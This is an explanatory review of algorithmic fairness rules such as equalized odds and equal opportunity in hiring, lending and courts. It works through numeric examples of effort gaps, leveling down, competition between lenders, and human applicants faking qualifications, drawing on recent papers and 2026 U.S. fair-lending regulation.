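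Mittelstadt and colleagues explain that rules such as equal opportunity require equal rates but do not specify how high the rates should be. Developers usually choose the most accurate system that satisfies the rule. They lose the least accuracy by changing the system's least certain decisions, upwards in one group and downwards in the other. When the researchers ran standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, the gaps narrowed partly because results got worse for the better-off group. Developers can miss this because they usually report only the difference between groups.

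In the pass/fail example, equalized odds levels down when measured by accuracy or effort. Decisions about A become less accurate and A's effort halves, while nothing changes for B. The leveling-down objection is weaker when measured by applicants' payoffs, because A's members gain and the firm bears the loss. It is strongest when the firm loses 1.4 on each unqualified person it accepts. Equal opportunity then allows average payoffs of 0.36 in A and 0.44 in B, but equalized odds leads the firm to reject everybody, which reduces both payoffs to zero.

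The loss may be temporary if it pushes the firm to develop a better test for B, and if the firm can do so at an acceptable cost. Hardt and colleagues themselves recommend adjusting a finished score only when investing in better features and more data is no longer an option.

Another reply applies when places are limited. The firm in the model can accept as many people as it likes, so rejecting a member of A does not open a place for anyone in B, as it would at a university with a fixed number of places. Mittelstadt and colleagues object only to losses that do nothing to help the worse-off group, so their objection would not apply to a place that moves from A to B.

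Their alternative is to set a minimum acceptable rate for every group and raise the rate of any group that falls below it. In the pass/fail example, a minimum true positive rate of 80% would stop the firm from rejecting all of B, without making decisions about A less accurate. But it would leave the effort gap at 40 points, because accepting exactly those who pass already meets that minimum. A minimum incentive of 0.6 in each group would close the gap, but B's current test cannot provide an incentive above 0.4.

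### Random decisions and group membership

A firm using a derived predictor may have to accept or reject some people at random, so applying again can improve their chances. In the pass/fail example, a member of A who fails has a 4/15 chance of acceptance, or about 27%. A second independent draw raises the chance to 46%. If everyone the firm rejects can reapply once at no cost and with the same test result, A's incentive to invest falls from 0.4 to 0.32 and its effort from 40% to 24%. Effort in B stays at 40% because the firm makes no random decisions there. The firm can prevent this effort gap from reopening by keeping each applicant's first draw.

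Equal opportunity avoids this problem when one fixed cutoff per group is enough to satisfy it. But separate cutoffs, like a derived predictor, require the firm to use each applicant's group in the decision.

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, as printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* (2011), bars American employers from adjusting scores or using different cutoffs on employment-related tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

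Lenders face a similar restriction, and federal regulators have also reduced the pressure on them to equalize outcomes. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)'s *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), in effect since July 21, 2026, changed the agency's rules on disparate impact, which occurs when a practice that does not mention group membership still harms one group more. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026), the agency will no longer use disparate-impact analysis to enforce the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

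The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the change on October 29 (Rouzer 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Some states are moving in the other direction. New Jersey adopted its own disparate-impact rule, and the Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it. The association argues that lenders could comply only by making race-conscious choices that federal law prohibits (Romero 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

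## When does equalized odds leave an acceptance gap?

Equalized odds closes the acceptance gap only if both groups respond to the same error rates with the same effort. Theorem 3 ensures this by assuming equal costs and equal stakes. If becoming qualified costs one group more, or acceptance is worth less to it, a firm can satisfy equalized odds exactly and still accept the groups at different rates.

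As noted earlier, when both groups face a true positive rate t and a false positive rate f,

acceptance gap = (π(A) − π(B)) × (t − f).

The investment condition gives the two qualification rates. If costs follow the distribution G_A in group A and G_B in group B, and the stakes are ω_A and ω_B, then

π(A) − π(B) = G_A(ω_A × (t − f)) − G_B(ω_B × (t − f)).

This is zero under Theorem 3's assumptions but usually not otherwise.

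### Higher costs in one group

In the pass/fail example, equalized odds gives both groups a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.4. Acceptance is worth 1 to everyone, so the incentive to invest is 0.4. Group A's costs are still spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.7, but group B's are now spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.8, and B makes up a tenth of all applicants.

As before, 40% of group A invest and the firm accepts 56% of the group. In group B, (0.4 − 0.3)/0.5 = 20% invest, and the firm accepts 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 48%. The acceptance gap is 8 percentage points, or 0.4 times the 20-point gap in investment rates.

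Lower stakes have the same effect as higher costs. If B had the same costs as A but acceptance was worth only 0.75 to its members, their incentive would be 0.3, and again 20% would invest.

The firm earns 3.2 per 100 members of A and loses 22.4 per 100 members of B. It keeps accepting people only because B is small. If B made up more than an eighth of applicants, the firm would lose money overall and reject everyone.

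A better test would help B but widen the acceptance gap. If the firm used A's more accurate test for both groups, the false positive rate would fall to 0.2 and the incentive would rise to 0.6. Effort would rise to 80% in A and 60% in B, and the firm would accept 68% of A and 56% of B. The acceptance gap would grow from 8 points to 12 because the effort gap would still be 20 points, but effort would have a larger effect on acceptance. A test accurate enough to raise the incentive to 0.8 would close the acceptance gap, since everyone in both groups would then invest.

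### Equal deterrence and unequal crime

Jung and colleagues prove a similar result for courts. In their model, each person compares what they would gain from a crime with an outside option, such as the income from a legal job. A person commits the crime if

gain from crime − outside option ≥ penalty × (TPR − FPR),

where the true positive rate is now the share of guilty people whom the court convicts, and the false positive rate is the share of innocent people whom it convicts. Groups can differ in their outside options, in what they gain from crime and in how much a conviction hurts them.

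If evidence relates to guilt in the same way in both groups, a court that wants to minimize crime uses the same threshold for both, so their error rates are equal. It convicts whenever the evidence is at least as common among guilty people as among innocent ones. The groups' crime rates still differ because the same deterrent leaves more people willing to commit a crime in the group with worse alternatives to crime.

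For example, suppose the court convicts 80% of guilty people and 20% of innocent people, and that despite this deterrent, 10% of one group and 20% of the other commit the crime. The court then convicts 26% of the first group and 32% of the second. The formula for the acceptance gap gives the same difference, 0.6 × 10 = 6 points.

Jung and colleagues contrast this rule with one that convicts everyone whose probability of guilt exceeds a fixed level. Under the second rule, a court would need less evidence to convict a member of the group with the higher crime rate. That rate helps predict guilt, but no individual controls it, so using it weakens the link between a person's own conduct and the verdict.

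This result depends heavily on the court's goal. Evidence right at the crime-minimising threshold is equally common among guilty and innocent people, so it does not change the odds of guilt. Someone just over the threshold is only as likely to be guilty as the average member of their group, which is 10% or 20% in the example, depending on the group. A court that also wanted to avoid convicting innocent people would demand more evidence, and it could have a reason to treat the groups differently, because a group's crime rate affects the share of its convicted members who are innocent.

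### Unequal inspection

A court can judge only the people whom the police investigate. Jung and colleagues add police officers who can inspect a limited number of people and want as many successful inspections as possible. If one group had a higher crime rate, the officers would inspect only that group, so they inspect both groups only when the crime rates are equal. The court's best rule still equalizes error rates, but only among people the police have inspected.

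Suppose the police inspect 40% of one group and 60% of the other, and 20% of each group commits a crime. With the same court as before, an innocent person's overall chance of conviction is 0.4 × 0.2 = 8% in the first group and 12% in the second. The court convicts about 13% of the first group and 19% of the second, even though their crime rates are equal and the court's records satisfy equalized odds. Jung and colleagues point out that researchers studying fair algorithms usually measure conditional error rates like the court's, because those are the ones they can compute from the data.

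Jung and colleagues compare groups whose responses to deterrence have the same shape but start from different levels. The way the police divide their inspections minimises total crime if each increase in deterrence prevents less crime than the one before, and maximises it if each increase prevents more.

### When evidence is more accurate for one group

If the evidence is more informative for one group, the crime-minimising court still deters each group as strongly as it can, but this generally no longer equalizes error rates. Jung and colleagues rank several fairness rules by how much crime remains under each. They assume that the evidence for both groups follows a distribution of the same general shape, such as a bell curve, and that guilt is easier to distinguish from noise in one group.

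Suppose that in each of two groups, the evidence against guilty people averages one point higher than the evidence against innocent people, with a standard deviation of 1 in the first group and 2 in the second. The strongest possible deterrents, measured by TPR − FPR, are 0.38 and 0.20. A court that must equalize only false positive rates, or only true positive rates, can still achieve 0.37 and 0.20. A court that must equalize the deterrents can achieve only 0.20 in both groups.

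In this setting, Jung and colleagues prove that equalizing either error rate alone always leaves less crime than equalizing deterrents. Equalized odds can do no better than equal deterrents, because equalizing both error rates also equalizes deterrents. It therefore leaves more crime than equalizing either rate alone, including under equal opportunity, which equalizes true positive rates. The crime-minimizing rule, which has no fairness requirement, leaves less crime than any of these.

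They also consider requiring equal crime rates. If the court can deter both groups equally well, it can equalize their crime rates only by weakening deterrence in the group with less crime. In the earlier example, crime in that group would have to rise from 10% to 20%. Equal crime rates are a better goal than equal deterrents only when the evidence is sufficiently more accurate for the group with worse outside options. The court can then use stronger deterrence to offset that group's stronger temptation.

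Jung and colleagues conclude that unequal error rates under a crime-minimising rule are a sign of an earlier problem, such as unequal inspection or unequal evidence, and that regulators should look for that problem before constraining the classifier. However, equalising inspection or evidence would not change the outside options, so a gap in crime could remain.

### Changing what acceptance is worth

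The remaining gap depends on stakes as well as error rates, so a firm or regulator could close it by changing the stakes. In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, the decision-maker first equalizes error rates by randomizing decisions, as a derived predictor does, and then sets a different reward for each group so that the same share of each becomes qualified.

In the example, raising the value of acceptance for group B from 1 to 1.25 raises its incentive to 1.25 × 0.4 = 0.5. Then (0.5 − 0.3)/0.5 = 40% of B invest, as in A:

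| | Group A | Group B, reward of 1 | Group B, reward of 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive to invest | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Qualification rate | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Acceptance rate | 56% | 48% | 56% |
| Qualified share of those accepted | 57% | 33% | 57% |
| Average payoff after costs | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.54 |

The higher reward also resolves the conflict between equal error rates and an equal share of qualified people among those accepted, because that conflict arises only when qualification rates differ. The paper's Theorem 1 proves that suitable rewards exist for any two groups, however much their costs and scores differ, and that these rewards need not discourage anyone from qualifying.

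The proof uses a simple procedure that is not meant to be the best. Applied to the two pass/fail tests, it would set the true positive rate at 0.83 and the false positive rate at 0.5, which gives an incentive of only 0.33 per unit of reward. The procedure also sets the reward to zero in the group with more people who would qualify anyway, although any positive reward would work if the other group's reward rose to match.

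If the firm funds the higher reward by paying an extra 0.25 to each member of B it accepts, the payments cost 14 per 100 members of B. When B makes up a tenth of applicants, the firm's profit per 100 applicants still rises from 0.64 to 1.8 after the payments. If B made up half of the applicants, the payments would cost more than the firm earns. A subsidy of 0.1 for each member of B who invests would have the same effect on effort and cost only 4 per 100 members, but the payer would have to know who had invested. The paper notes that private costs may be impossible to observe or change.

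### When unequal rewards are unavoidable

Whether equal rewards can close the gap depends on how the two groups' cost distributions compare. If, at every possible cost, a smaller share of group B than of group A could qualify for that amount or less, B's cost distribution stochastically dominates A's. By the paper's Corollary 2, equalized odds and equal qualification rates then require a larger reward for B.

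Group B's costs in the example almost meet this condition. The two shares are equal only at costs so low that nobody can qualify or so high that everybody can. With the error rates at 0.8 and 0.4, equal rewards would therefore close the gap only if they were at least 2, so that everyone invested, or at most 0.5, so that nobody did.

If the two distributions cross in between, some equal reward produces equal effort. The paper gives three examples with bell-shaped cost distributions, in which people with negative costs would qualify without a reward:

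| Costs in group X | Costs in group Y | Qualify without a reward | Remedy | Qualify with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, s.d. 1 | Mean 1, s.d. 1 | X 50%, Y 16% | Reward for Y only | 50% of each |
| Mean 0, s.d. 2 | Mean 1, s.d. 1 | X 50%, Y 16% | Same reward for both | 84% of each |
| Mean 0, s.d. 2 | Mean −1, s.d. 1 | X 50%, Y 84% | Same negative reward for both | 16% of each |

In the second row, Y's costs are higher on average but vary less, so a large enough reward brings both groups to the same rate. In the third row, the cost distributions cross only at a negative cost, so equal treatment can produce equal effort only by making acceptance a penalty, which discourages people who would have qualified anyway. Giving the groups different rewards would avoid this.

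The main objection to unequal rewards is that the same decision has different consequences for different groups. In the first table, an accepted member of B receives 1.25 and an accepted member of A receives 1, whether qualified or not. Group B's average payoff rises above A's, partly because its accepted unqualified members also receive the larger reward. An employer that paid one group more for the same job would replace unequal acceptance with unequal pay.

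*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* treats this as a real drawback and does not recommend unequal rewards in general. It notes that means-tested benefits and fines that rise with income already attach different consequences to the same decision. But these policies depend on income, so they are easier to defend than rewards based on race or sex. A firm may also have little control over the stakes, as when a university's applicants care mainly about what they will earn after graduating.

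### Waiting for the population to change

In *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning*, Somerstep, Ritov and Sun (2024) try to close the gap without paying the groups differently. They model a labour market in which older workers gradually retire and new ones decide how much to invest under the current hiring policy. The employer chooses a policy intended to produce, in the long run, a workforce in which both groups have the same productivity, acceptance rates and error rates.

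They first prove that this is impossible if the employer can adjust only one cutoff per group. In their model, the test works equally well for both groups, so equal error rates require the same cutoff. If one group starts with less skill or has higher costs of improving, the same cutoff leaves it less productive. In Coate and Loury's game, if costs have no upper limit and are higher throughout one group, the only equal outcome is one in which nobody invests. This agrees with Corollary 2, since the employer pays everyone the same wage.

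The result changes if workers have many skills and can improve only some of them. The employer can then weight each skill differently for each group. The weights on improvable skills determine how much workers invest, and the weights on fixed skills let the employer adjust error rates without affecting investment. In one version of the proof, improvement costs one group twice as much as the other. The employer gives that group's improvable skills twice as much weight and its fixed skills half as much, after accounting for how much each skill adds to productivity. Both groups then improve by the same amount and face the same error rates.

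Somerstep and colleagues describe this as reform without unequal treatment, because every group-level measure ends up equal. Yet people with identical skills but from different groups can have different chances of being hired. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* argues that such reform relies implicitly on differential treatment, which unequal stakes make explicit. The paper also assumes that differences in costs and test accuracy persist, while Somerstep and colleagues' approach steers the population towards a state in which the groups respond alike.

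Somerstep and colleagues acknowledge a limitation of the approach, which is that the employer must know how workers will respond to each policy. Their proofs also cover only one disadvantage at a time, either lower initial skill or higher costs. In a simulated market with both, their algorithm nearly eliminated the disparities among the workers used to fit it, but not among new workers.

### Several lenders

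Even with equal costs and stakes, applicants can have unequal chances when they apply to more than one lender. *Fairness under Competition* (Gradwohl, Shapira and Tenneholtz, 2025) studies two lenders that each satisfy equal opportunity, and measures the difference between groups in the share of qualified applicants who receive at least one offer. The acceptance gap, by contrast, includes unqualified applicants and concerns a single firm.

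Suppose each lender wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants in both groups. For group A, the lenders use separate models whose mistakes are unrelated, so both reject a qualified applicant 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. For group B, neither lender has enough data, so both buy the same score from another company and reject the same 20% of qualified applicants. Each lender has the same error rate for qualified applicants in both groups, but 96% of A's qualified applicants get at least one offer, compared with 80% of B's.

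More generally, if each lender wrongly rejects a share β of qualified applicants, the gap is β × (1 − β) times the difference between the groups in how strongly the lenders' decisions are correlated. A similar gap arises when the lenders serve different people. If both lenders serve everyone in A, but half of B can apply to only one lender, 96% of qualified applicants in A get an offer, compared with 88% in B. Better predictions reduce the largest possible gap in both cases.

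Equalized odds would not prevent this problem, although Gradwohl and colleagues don't model investment. If each lender also accepts 40% of unqualified applicants in both groups, 64% of A's unqualified applicants get at least one offer, compared with 40% of B's. When one offer is enough, the incentive to qualify is 0.96 − 0.64 = 0.32 in A and 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 in B, so A has less reason to qualify despite its better access to credit. If the cost of qualifying ranges from 0.2 to 0.7 in both groups and the lenders keep the same error rates, 24% of A and 40% of B would invest.

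The gap also depends on how much a second offer is worth. Gradwohl and colleagues show that the gap disappears if two offers are worth exactly twice as much as one, because each group receives the same number of offers per qualified applicant. If two offers are worth more than twice as much as one, the group with the more correlated decisions has the advantage.

Correcting each lender's model separately can make the overall result less equal. Gradwohl and colleagues tested this with about 890,000 loans from Lending Club, an online lending platform. The data had no demographic information, so they compared people with and without a mortgage. In three experiments with two lenders competing for the same borrowers, they trained simple models and then adjusted each one to satisfy equal opportunity. The adjustment widened the overall gap in nearly 80% of runs with 300 training examples and in 16%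 to 30% of runs with 100,000.

These percentages show how often the gap widened, not by how much. In the one run described in detail, it grew from 0.02 to 0.44 percentage points. Larger differences would require lenders' decisions to be much more correlated for one group than for the other, as in the shared-score example.

### How far rejected applicants are from approval

Two groups can have the same acceptance rate even though rejected members of one group would have to change much more to be accepted. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (Fang, Chen and Ansell, 2026) measures the smallest change that would get each rejected applicant approved. For example, one applicant might need to earn $200 more and another $400 more. The paper then compares the averages for men and women.

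This measure covers only the people the lender rejects and depends on how far they are from approval, so it differs from both the effort gap and the acceptance gap. If a lender approves everyone who scores at least 100 and rejects half of each group, the acceptance rates are equal. But if the rejected members of A all score 95 and those of B all score 80, the rejected members of B need 20 more points for approval, while those of A need only 5.

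The calculation weights each change by its difficulty. Changes that a borrower cannot make, such as to the purpose of the loan, get a prohibitively high weight. A second version of the measure accounts for actions that change several features at once, as when borrowing less also reduces the loan relative to the value of the house. For one rejected applicant earning $92,000, the easiest plan was to add a co-borrower, raise their credit score by 13 points, earn about $25,000 more, borrow $1,740 less and slightly reduce the ratio of debt to income. The researchers chose the weights, and different choices could give different distances. Also, a change that raises the score does not always make the applicant more likely to repay.

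Fang and colleagues linked American mortgage applications to repayment records and analysed 9,195 loans from 2018. About 93% of both men and women avoided a serious default, and their average credit scores were almost the same. They trained models to satisfy demographic parity, equalized odds or equal shares of reliable borrowers among those approved. Under all three rules, rejected women were further from approval on average than rejected men.

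The size of this difference is uncertain because it varied considerably across the five runs. The equalized-odds model also still had a small difference in error rates. A more basic limitation is that every borrower in the data had received a mortgage. The "rejected" applicants are those the researchers' model would have turned down, so nobody observed them trying to qualify again.

Training the model with a penalty for unequal distances reduced the difference by more than half, with little loss of accuracy. The version that allowed for linked changes reduced it by more than 90%, but made predictions less accurate and increased expected losses from default. Fang and colleagues also found that lenders' revenue fell under the simpler version, probably because the model rejected some borderline applicants it would otherwise have approved.

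That result points to a weakness in the measure. Since it averages only over rejected applicants, a lender can reduce a group's average distance by rejecting more people who are close to the cutoff. The distances would become more equal, but fewer people would get loans. A regulator would need to check acceptance rates as well. Fang and colleagues say that unequal distances don't prove unfair treatment, because rejected members of one group may have a higher risk of default.

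## What if applicants can fake qualifications?

Theorem 3 assumes that an applicant's score depends only on group, qualification and chance, so applicants can improve their prospects only by becoming qualified. In practice, a student can pay someone else to sit an exam, and a borrower can pay to be added to a stranger's credit card account, which puts that account's good record on the borrower's file. Researchers call this manipulation or gaming, and distinguish it from real improvement. Manipulation raises the score without making the applicant more likely to repay a loan or do a job well, so it can change the error rates after the firm has set its rule.

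In the pass/fail example, equalized odds led the firm to accept everyone who passes and nobody who fails in group B, but 14/15 of those who pass and 4/15 of those who fail in group A. Now suppose that acceptance is worth 1 to an applicant, and that one in four people who fail can buy a forged pass for 0.8. In A, a pass raises the chance of acceptance by only 2/3, so nobody buys one. In B, it raises the chance from zero to one, so everyone who can buy one does. B's true positive rate rises from 0.80 to 0.85, and its false positive rate from 0.40 to 0.55.

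Forgery also weakens B's incentive to qualify, because unqualified people fail more often and so benefit more from forging. The incentive falls from 0.40 to 0.38, and effort falls from 40% to 36%.

| | A's TPR, FPR | B's TPR, FPR | A's effort | B's effort | A accepted | B accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No forgery | 0.80, 0.40 | 0.80, 0.40 | 40% | 40% | 56% | 56% |
| Forgery, same rule | 0.80, 0.40 | 0.85, 0.55 | 40% | 36% | 56% | 66% |
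| Forgery, updated rule | 0.85, 0.55 | 0.85, 0.55 | 20% | 36% | 61% | 66% |

In the last row, the firm measures B's new error rates and matches them in A by accepting 95% of those who pass and 45% of those who fail. The rule again satisfies equalized odds, but the effort gap grows from 4 points to 16. A's incentive is now 0.85 − 0.55 = 0.30. B's is still 0.38, because unqualified members of B spend more on forgeries than qualified ones do, and error rates do not include that expense. The firm also loses money on B once forgery begins, so it would keep accepting people from B only if it had committed to doing so.

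### Why stricter fair rules can backfire

*Group-Fair Classification with Strategic Agents* (Estornell, Das and colleagues, 2023) compared ordinary classifiers, trained only for accuracy, with group-fair classifiers, trained for both accuracy and a smaller gap between groups. The researchers measured the gap in acceptance rates, true positive rates or false positive rates, one at a time, so they did not directly test equalized odds. They trained the classifiers on honest data. Each rejected applicant then altered their features if doing so would get them accepted at a cost within a fixed budget, and the researchers measured the gap again.

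They used five standard data sets on incomes, crime in different communities, bar exam results, school mathematics grades and credit. The groups differed by gender, race or age. The records describe real people and places, but the researchers calculated the faking rather than observing it.

The group-fair classifier often ended up with a larger gap than the ordinary one. Estornell and colleagues call this a fairness reversal. They describe reversals as "quite common" but give no overall count. An earlier version of the work, *Unfairness Despite Awareness* (2021), reports that reversals were common in the law school and crime data for every combination of method and fairness measure. In data on criminal reoffending, they were infrequent when the classifiers used many features.

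A reversal can occur when the fair classifier narrows the gap by being more selective, which mainly means rejecting members of the advantaged group. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 50 to 100 in the advantaged group and from 0 to 100 in the other, and the firm uses one cutoff for everybody. If applicants can fake up to 30 extra points, a cutoff of 80 lets in everyone whose true score is at least 50.

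| Cutoff | Accepted before faking | Gap | Accepted after faking | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (ordinary) | 80% and 40% | 40 | 100% and 70% | 30 |
| 80 (fair, more selective) | 40% and 20% | 20 | 100% and 50% | 50 |
| 20 (fair, more inclusive) | 100% and 80% | 20 | 100% and 100% | 0 |

Both fair cutoffs halve the acceptance gap when nobody fakes. The selective cutoff does this by rejecting many members of the advantaged group who score between 60 and 80. These applicants are close enough to the cutoff to get back in easily by faking, while many members of the other group are too far below it to do the same. The inclusive cutoff already accepts the whole advantaged group, so only the other group can gain from faking. If the percentages describe qualified applicants only, the same table shows how faking changes true positive rates under equal opportunity.

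In this example, the selective cutoff has the larger gap only if applicants can add more than 20 but fewer than 80 points by faking. If they can add 80 points, everyone passes both the ordinary and the selective cutoff.

Estornell and colleagues prove that if the fair classifier accepts only some of the people the ordinary one accepts, and nobody else, some budget produces a reversal. With a single score, a fair classifier that accepts more people than the ordinary one never causes a reversal, provided that the gap and the classifier's total error each have only one turning point as the cutoff rises.

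The data show examples of both approaches. When predicting high incomes, the fair classifier cut the acceptance rate from 63% to 42% for men and from 45% to 39% for women, and it became less fair than the ordinary classifier once applicants faked qualifications. When predicting bar exam results, it raised the rate for non-white students from 35% to 51% and barely changed the rate for white students. In that case, it stayed fairer than the ordinary classifier over a broad range of budgets for faking.

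Training tends to produce a selective classifier when many members of the advantaged group score just above the ordinary cutoff. Reversals are most likely when the designer gives fairness a moderate weight, and unlikely when fairness outweighs everything else. The firm may not mind a reversal, because the selective classifier lets in fewer fakers and can become more accurate than the ordinary one.

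Reversals were even larger when the classifier used group membership and applicants could lie about it. A derived predictor has the same weakness. In the pass/fail example, if applicants can freely claim to be in either group after the test, those who pass will claim to be in B and those who fail will claim to be in A. The true positive rate is then 85% in both groups, but the false positive rate is 41% in A and 56% in B. Effort would be 48% in A and 19% in B.

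### When fairness rules encourage cheating

*Fairness Interventions as (Dis)Incentives for Strategic Manipulation* (Zhang, Khalili and colleagues, 2022) studies a kind of cheating closely related to the investment game. An unqualified applicant can pay to receive a score that looks like a qualified person's, for instance by hiring a qualified person to take an exam. This raises the chance of acceptance from the false positive rate to the true positive rate, so the benefit of cheating equals the incentive to invest. A firm that makes studying more worthwhile therefore also makes cheating more worthwhile. The paper takes applicants' qualifications as fixed, but if they could also study, someone who could cheat for $2,000 would study only if studying cost less than that.

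The paper covers equal opportunity and demographic parity, but the same reasoning applies to equalized odds. Equal error rates give unqualified people in both groups the same incentive to cheat. If cheating is also equally hard for both groups, their false positive rates rise equally. If it is easier for one group, the rates diverge. Suppose the rule accepts 80% of qualified applicants and 40% of unqualified applicants who don't cheat. If a quarter of unqualified people cheat in one group and half do in the other, the false positive rates rise to 50% and 60%.

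Equal opportunity is more robust in this model. Qualified people have no reason to cheat, so true positive rates that are equal before cheating stay equal afterwards. Acceptance rates can change, because Zhang, Khalili and colleagues impose demographic parity on the scores people would have had without cheating.

A fairness rule can encourage or discourage cheating, depending on where it moves each group's cutoff. Cheating, like investing, pays most when the cutoff is where the likelihood ratio is 1. Suppose scores in both groups average 0 for unqualified people and 1 for qualified people, with a standard deviation of 1. The likelihood ratio is then 1 at a score of 0.5. Most of group A is qualified, so the firm sets a lenient cutoff of −0.5 for A. Most of group B is unqualified, so it sets a strict cutoff of 1.2 for B. With stakes of $10,000, cheating is worth about $2,400 in A and $3,100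 in B.

Equal opportunity requires one cutoff for both groups here, because their scores have the same distributions. If the firm compromises at 0.4, cheating becomes worth $3,800 in both groups. If A is much larger, the firm may choose −0.4, which makes cheating worth $2,600. That encourages cheating in A and discourages it in B. No cutoff between the original two can discourage cheating in both groups, which agrees with a result in the paper. Demographic parity can, because it allows separate cutoffs.

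A firm that anticipates cheating moves its cutoffs away from the level at which applicants gain most from cheating. It becomes more lenient with a mostly qualified group and stricter with a mostly unqualified one. This always reduces cheating but can widen the gap between the groups. In a simulation with American credit scores and no fairness rule, the gap in true positive rates between white and black borrowers was 14 percentage points when the lender ignored cheating and 36 when it anticipated cheating. The gap reached 56 points when cheating was easier for black borrowers. The researchers had no real data on how hard it is to cheat, so they chose the difficulty themselves.

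### Choosing between improving and faking

In *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025), every applicant can improve, fake qualifications or do nothing. Improving costs more than faking but tends to raise the score further, and it makes an unqualified person qualified.

In their simulation, scores run from 0 to 1 and acceptance adds 1 to an applicant's payoff. Faking subtracts 0.2 from the payoff and raises the score by between 0.07 and 0.45. Improving subtracts 0.3 and raises an unqualified person's score by between 0.45 and 0.85. An unqualified applicant who is 0.05 below the cutoff would reach it either way, so they fake because faking reduces their payoff less. One who is 0.5 below cannot reach the cutoff by faking, so they improve. One who is 0.9 below cannot reach it either way, so they do nothing.

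A fairness rule usually lowers the disadvantaged group's cutoff and raises the other group's. If the cutoff falls by 0.45, the applicant who was 0.5 below it is now only 0.05 below, and fakes instead of improving. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh prove that, under certain conditions, equal opportunity and demographic parity each reduce improvement in the disadvantaged group and increase it in the advantaged group. This can happen even if improving and faking cost both groups the same and work equally well for both.

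Applicants may respond to a selection rule by faking qualifications or by improving them. A firm that ignores these responses equalizes true positive rates or acceptance rates on the scores people had before responding, so its rule is no longer fair once they respond. A firm that anticipates the responses equalizes the rates that will result from them, but to do this it must know in advance how much money or effort faking and improving take and how well each works.

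In simulations with the credit scores of black and white borrowers, both fairness rules reduced improvement among black borrowers when the firm ignored responses. The anticipating firm set higher cutoffs and ended up with more qualified people in both groups under either rule. The difference between the firms was largest under demographic parity. The firm that ignored responses greatly lowered the cutoff for black borrowers, whereas the anticipating firm needed only a small change because more black borrowers improved. However, higher cutoffs can force some qualified people to fake in order to get in.

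The simulation probably exaggerates how far applicants can move. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh base their ranges on reports that improvement adds 45 to 85 points to a credit score and manipulation adds 7 to 45. Ordinary credit scores run from 300 to 850. A gain of 45 points is therefore about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, much less than the 0.45 in the simulation. With smaller gains, fewer people far below the cutoff would have a reason to improve.

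### Newer methods

*Beyond Independent Manipulation* (2026) reports that research in this area now typically applies group fairness rules to decisions made after people have manipulated their features. One recent method also controls what applicants know about the rule, and another directly limits the gap in effort between groups.

In *Partial Fairness Awareness*, Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that announcing a fairness rule helps the advantaged group exploit it, while hiding the rule increases the number of qualified people rejected. As a compromise, they propose publishing a list of possible rules without revealing which one is in force. The list might contain demographic parity, equalized odds, equal shares of qualified people among those accepted, and no rule at all. Applicants learn from repeated decisions which rule is likely and adjust their features accordingly.

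The researchers tested this on three real data sets and one simulated set, with a firm that used demographic parity. After applicants had responded, the gap in acceptance rates was smaller than with an announced rule, and the firm accepted more qualified people than with a hidden one. The theorems guarantee a smaller expected gap than under an announced rule, but not an equal outcome. In tests of different learning speeds, the gap was 17 to 18 percentage points after five rounds and 19 to 20 points after 40.

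The advantage may also be temporary. Lv and colleagues prove that applicants eventually work out which rule the firm is using. Applicants would then know as much as if the firm had announced it.

*Desirable Effort Fairness and Optimality Trade-offs in Strategic Learning* (Efthymiou, Fedorova and Podimata, 2025) limits the difference in effort between groups instead of constraining error or acceptance rates. A regulator decides which features people should be encouraged to improve, such as education, and how to measure the difference in effort. The firm then chooses how large a difference to tolerate and looks for the best scoring rule within that limit. The limit applies to effort after people respond, so it addresses the effort gap more directly than a rule on error rates does. It does not guarantee equal qualification rates, because the groups may start from different levels.

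Suppose a firm's score gives education a weight of *w*, and the burden of effort *e* is *e*²/2 in group A and *e*² in group B. Applicants who maximize their score minus this burden choose an effort of *w* in A and *w*/2 in B. With a weight of 1, the efforts are 1 and 0.5. If the difference in effort must not exceed 0.1, the weight can be at most 0.2. This gives both groups less reason to study, and their efforts fall to 0.2 and 0.1. With several features, the firm could instead shift weight towards those that are about equally hard for both groups to improve.

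Efthymiou and colleagues calculated how much such limits reduce accuracy, using American income data and assumed values for how burdensome effort is. They compared groups divided by age, country and education, and treated education, occupation and type of employer as the features to encourage. The limit reduced accuracy most for the groups divided by education, even when the firm tolerated fairly large differences. For those groups, the features that best predicted income were also the ones on which the groups differed most.

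## Do people adjust their effort as the models assume?

The results on effort gaps assume that people invest more when qualifying adds more to their chance of acceptance, and that low expectations of a group can lead its members to behave in ways that confirm those expectations. Komiyama and Shimao's simulation cannot test the first assumption because it calculates effort from the investment condition. Other researchers have tested the assumed behaviour in real pupils, cashiers and laboratory participants by studying changes in quotas, subsidies or managers. None of these studies imposed equal opportunity or equalized odds, so they do not test the rules themselves.

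### Effort when a prize is within reach

Cotton, Hickman and Price (2022), in *Affirmative Action and Human Capital Investment*, paid school pupils according to their rank in a mathematics exam and tracked how much they studied on a mathematics website. The pupils came from two adjacent grades, and the younger grade served as the disadvantaged group because it had studied a year less mathematics. The researchers randomly assigned each pupil to one of two contests. In one, both grades competed for the same prizes. In the other, the younger grade had its own proportional share of the prizes, so its pupils competed only with each other.

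Most of the younger pupils studied more and did better in the exam when they had their own prizes. The most able of them did worse, but the average effect on both study and exam results was positive.

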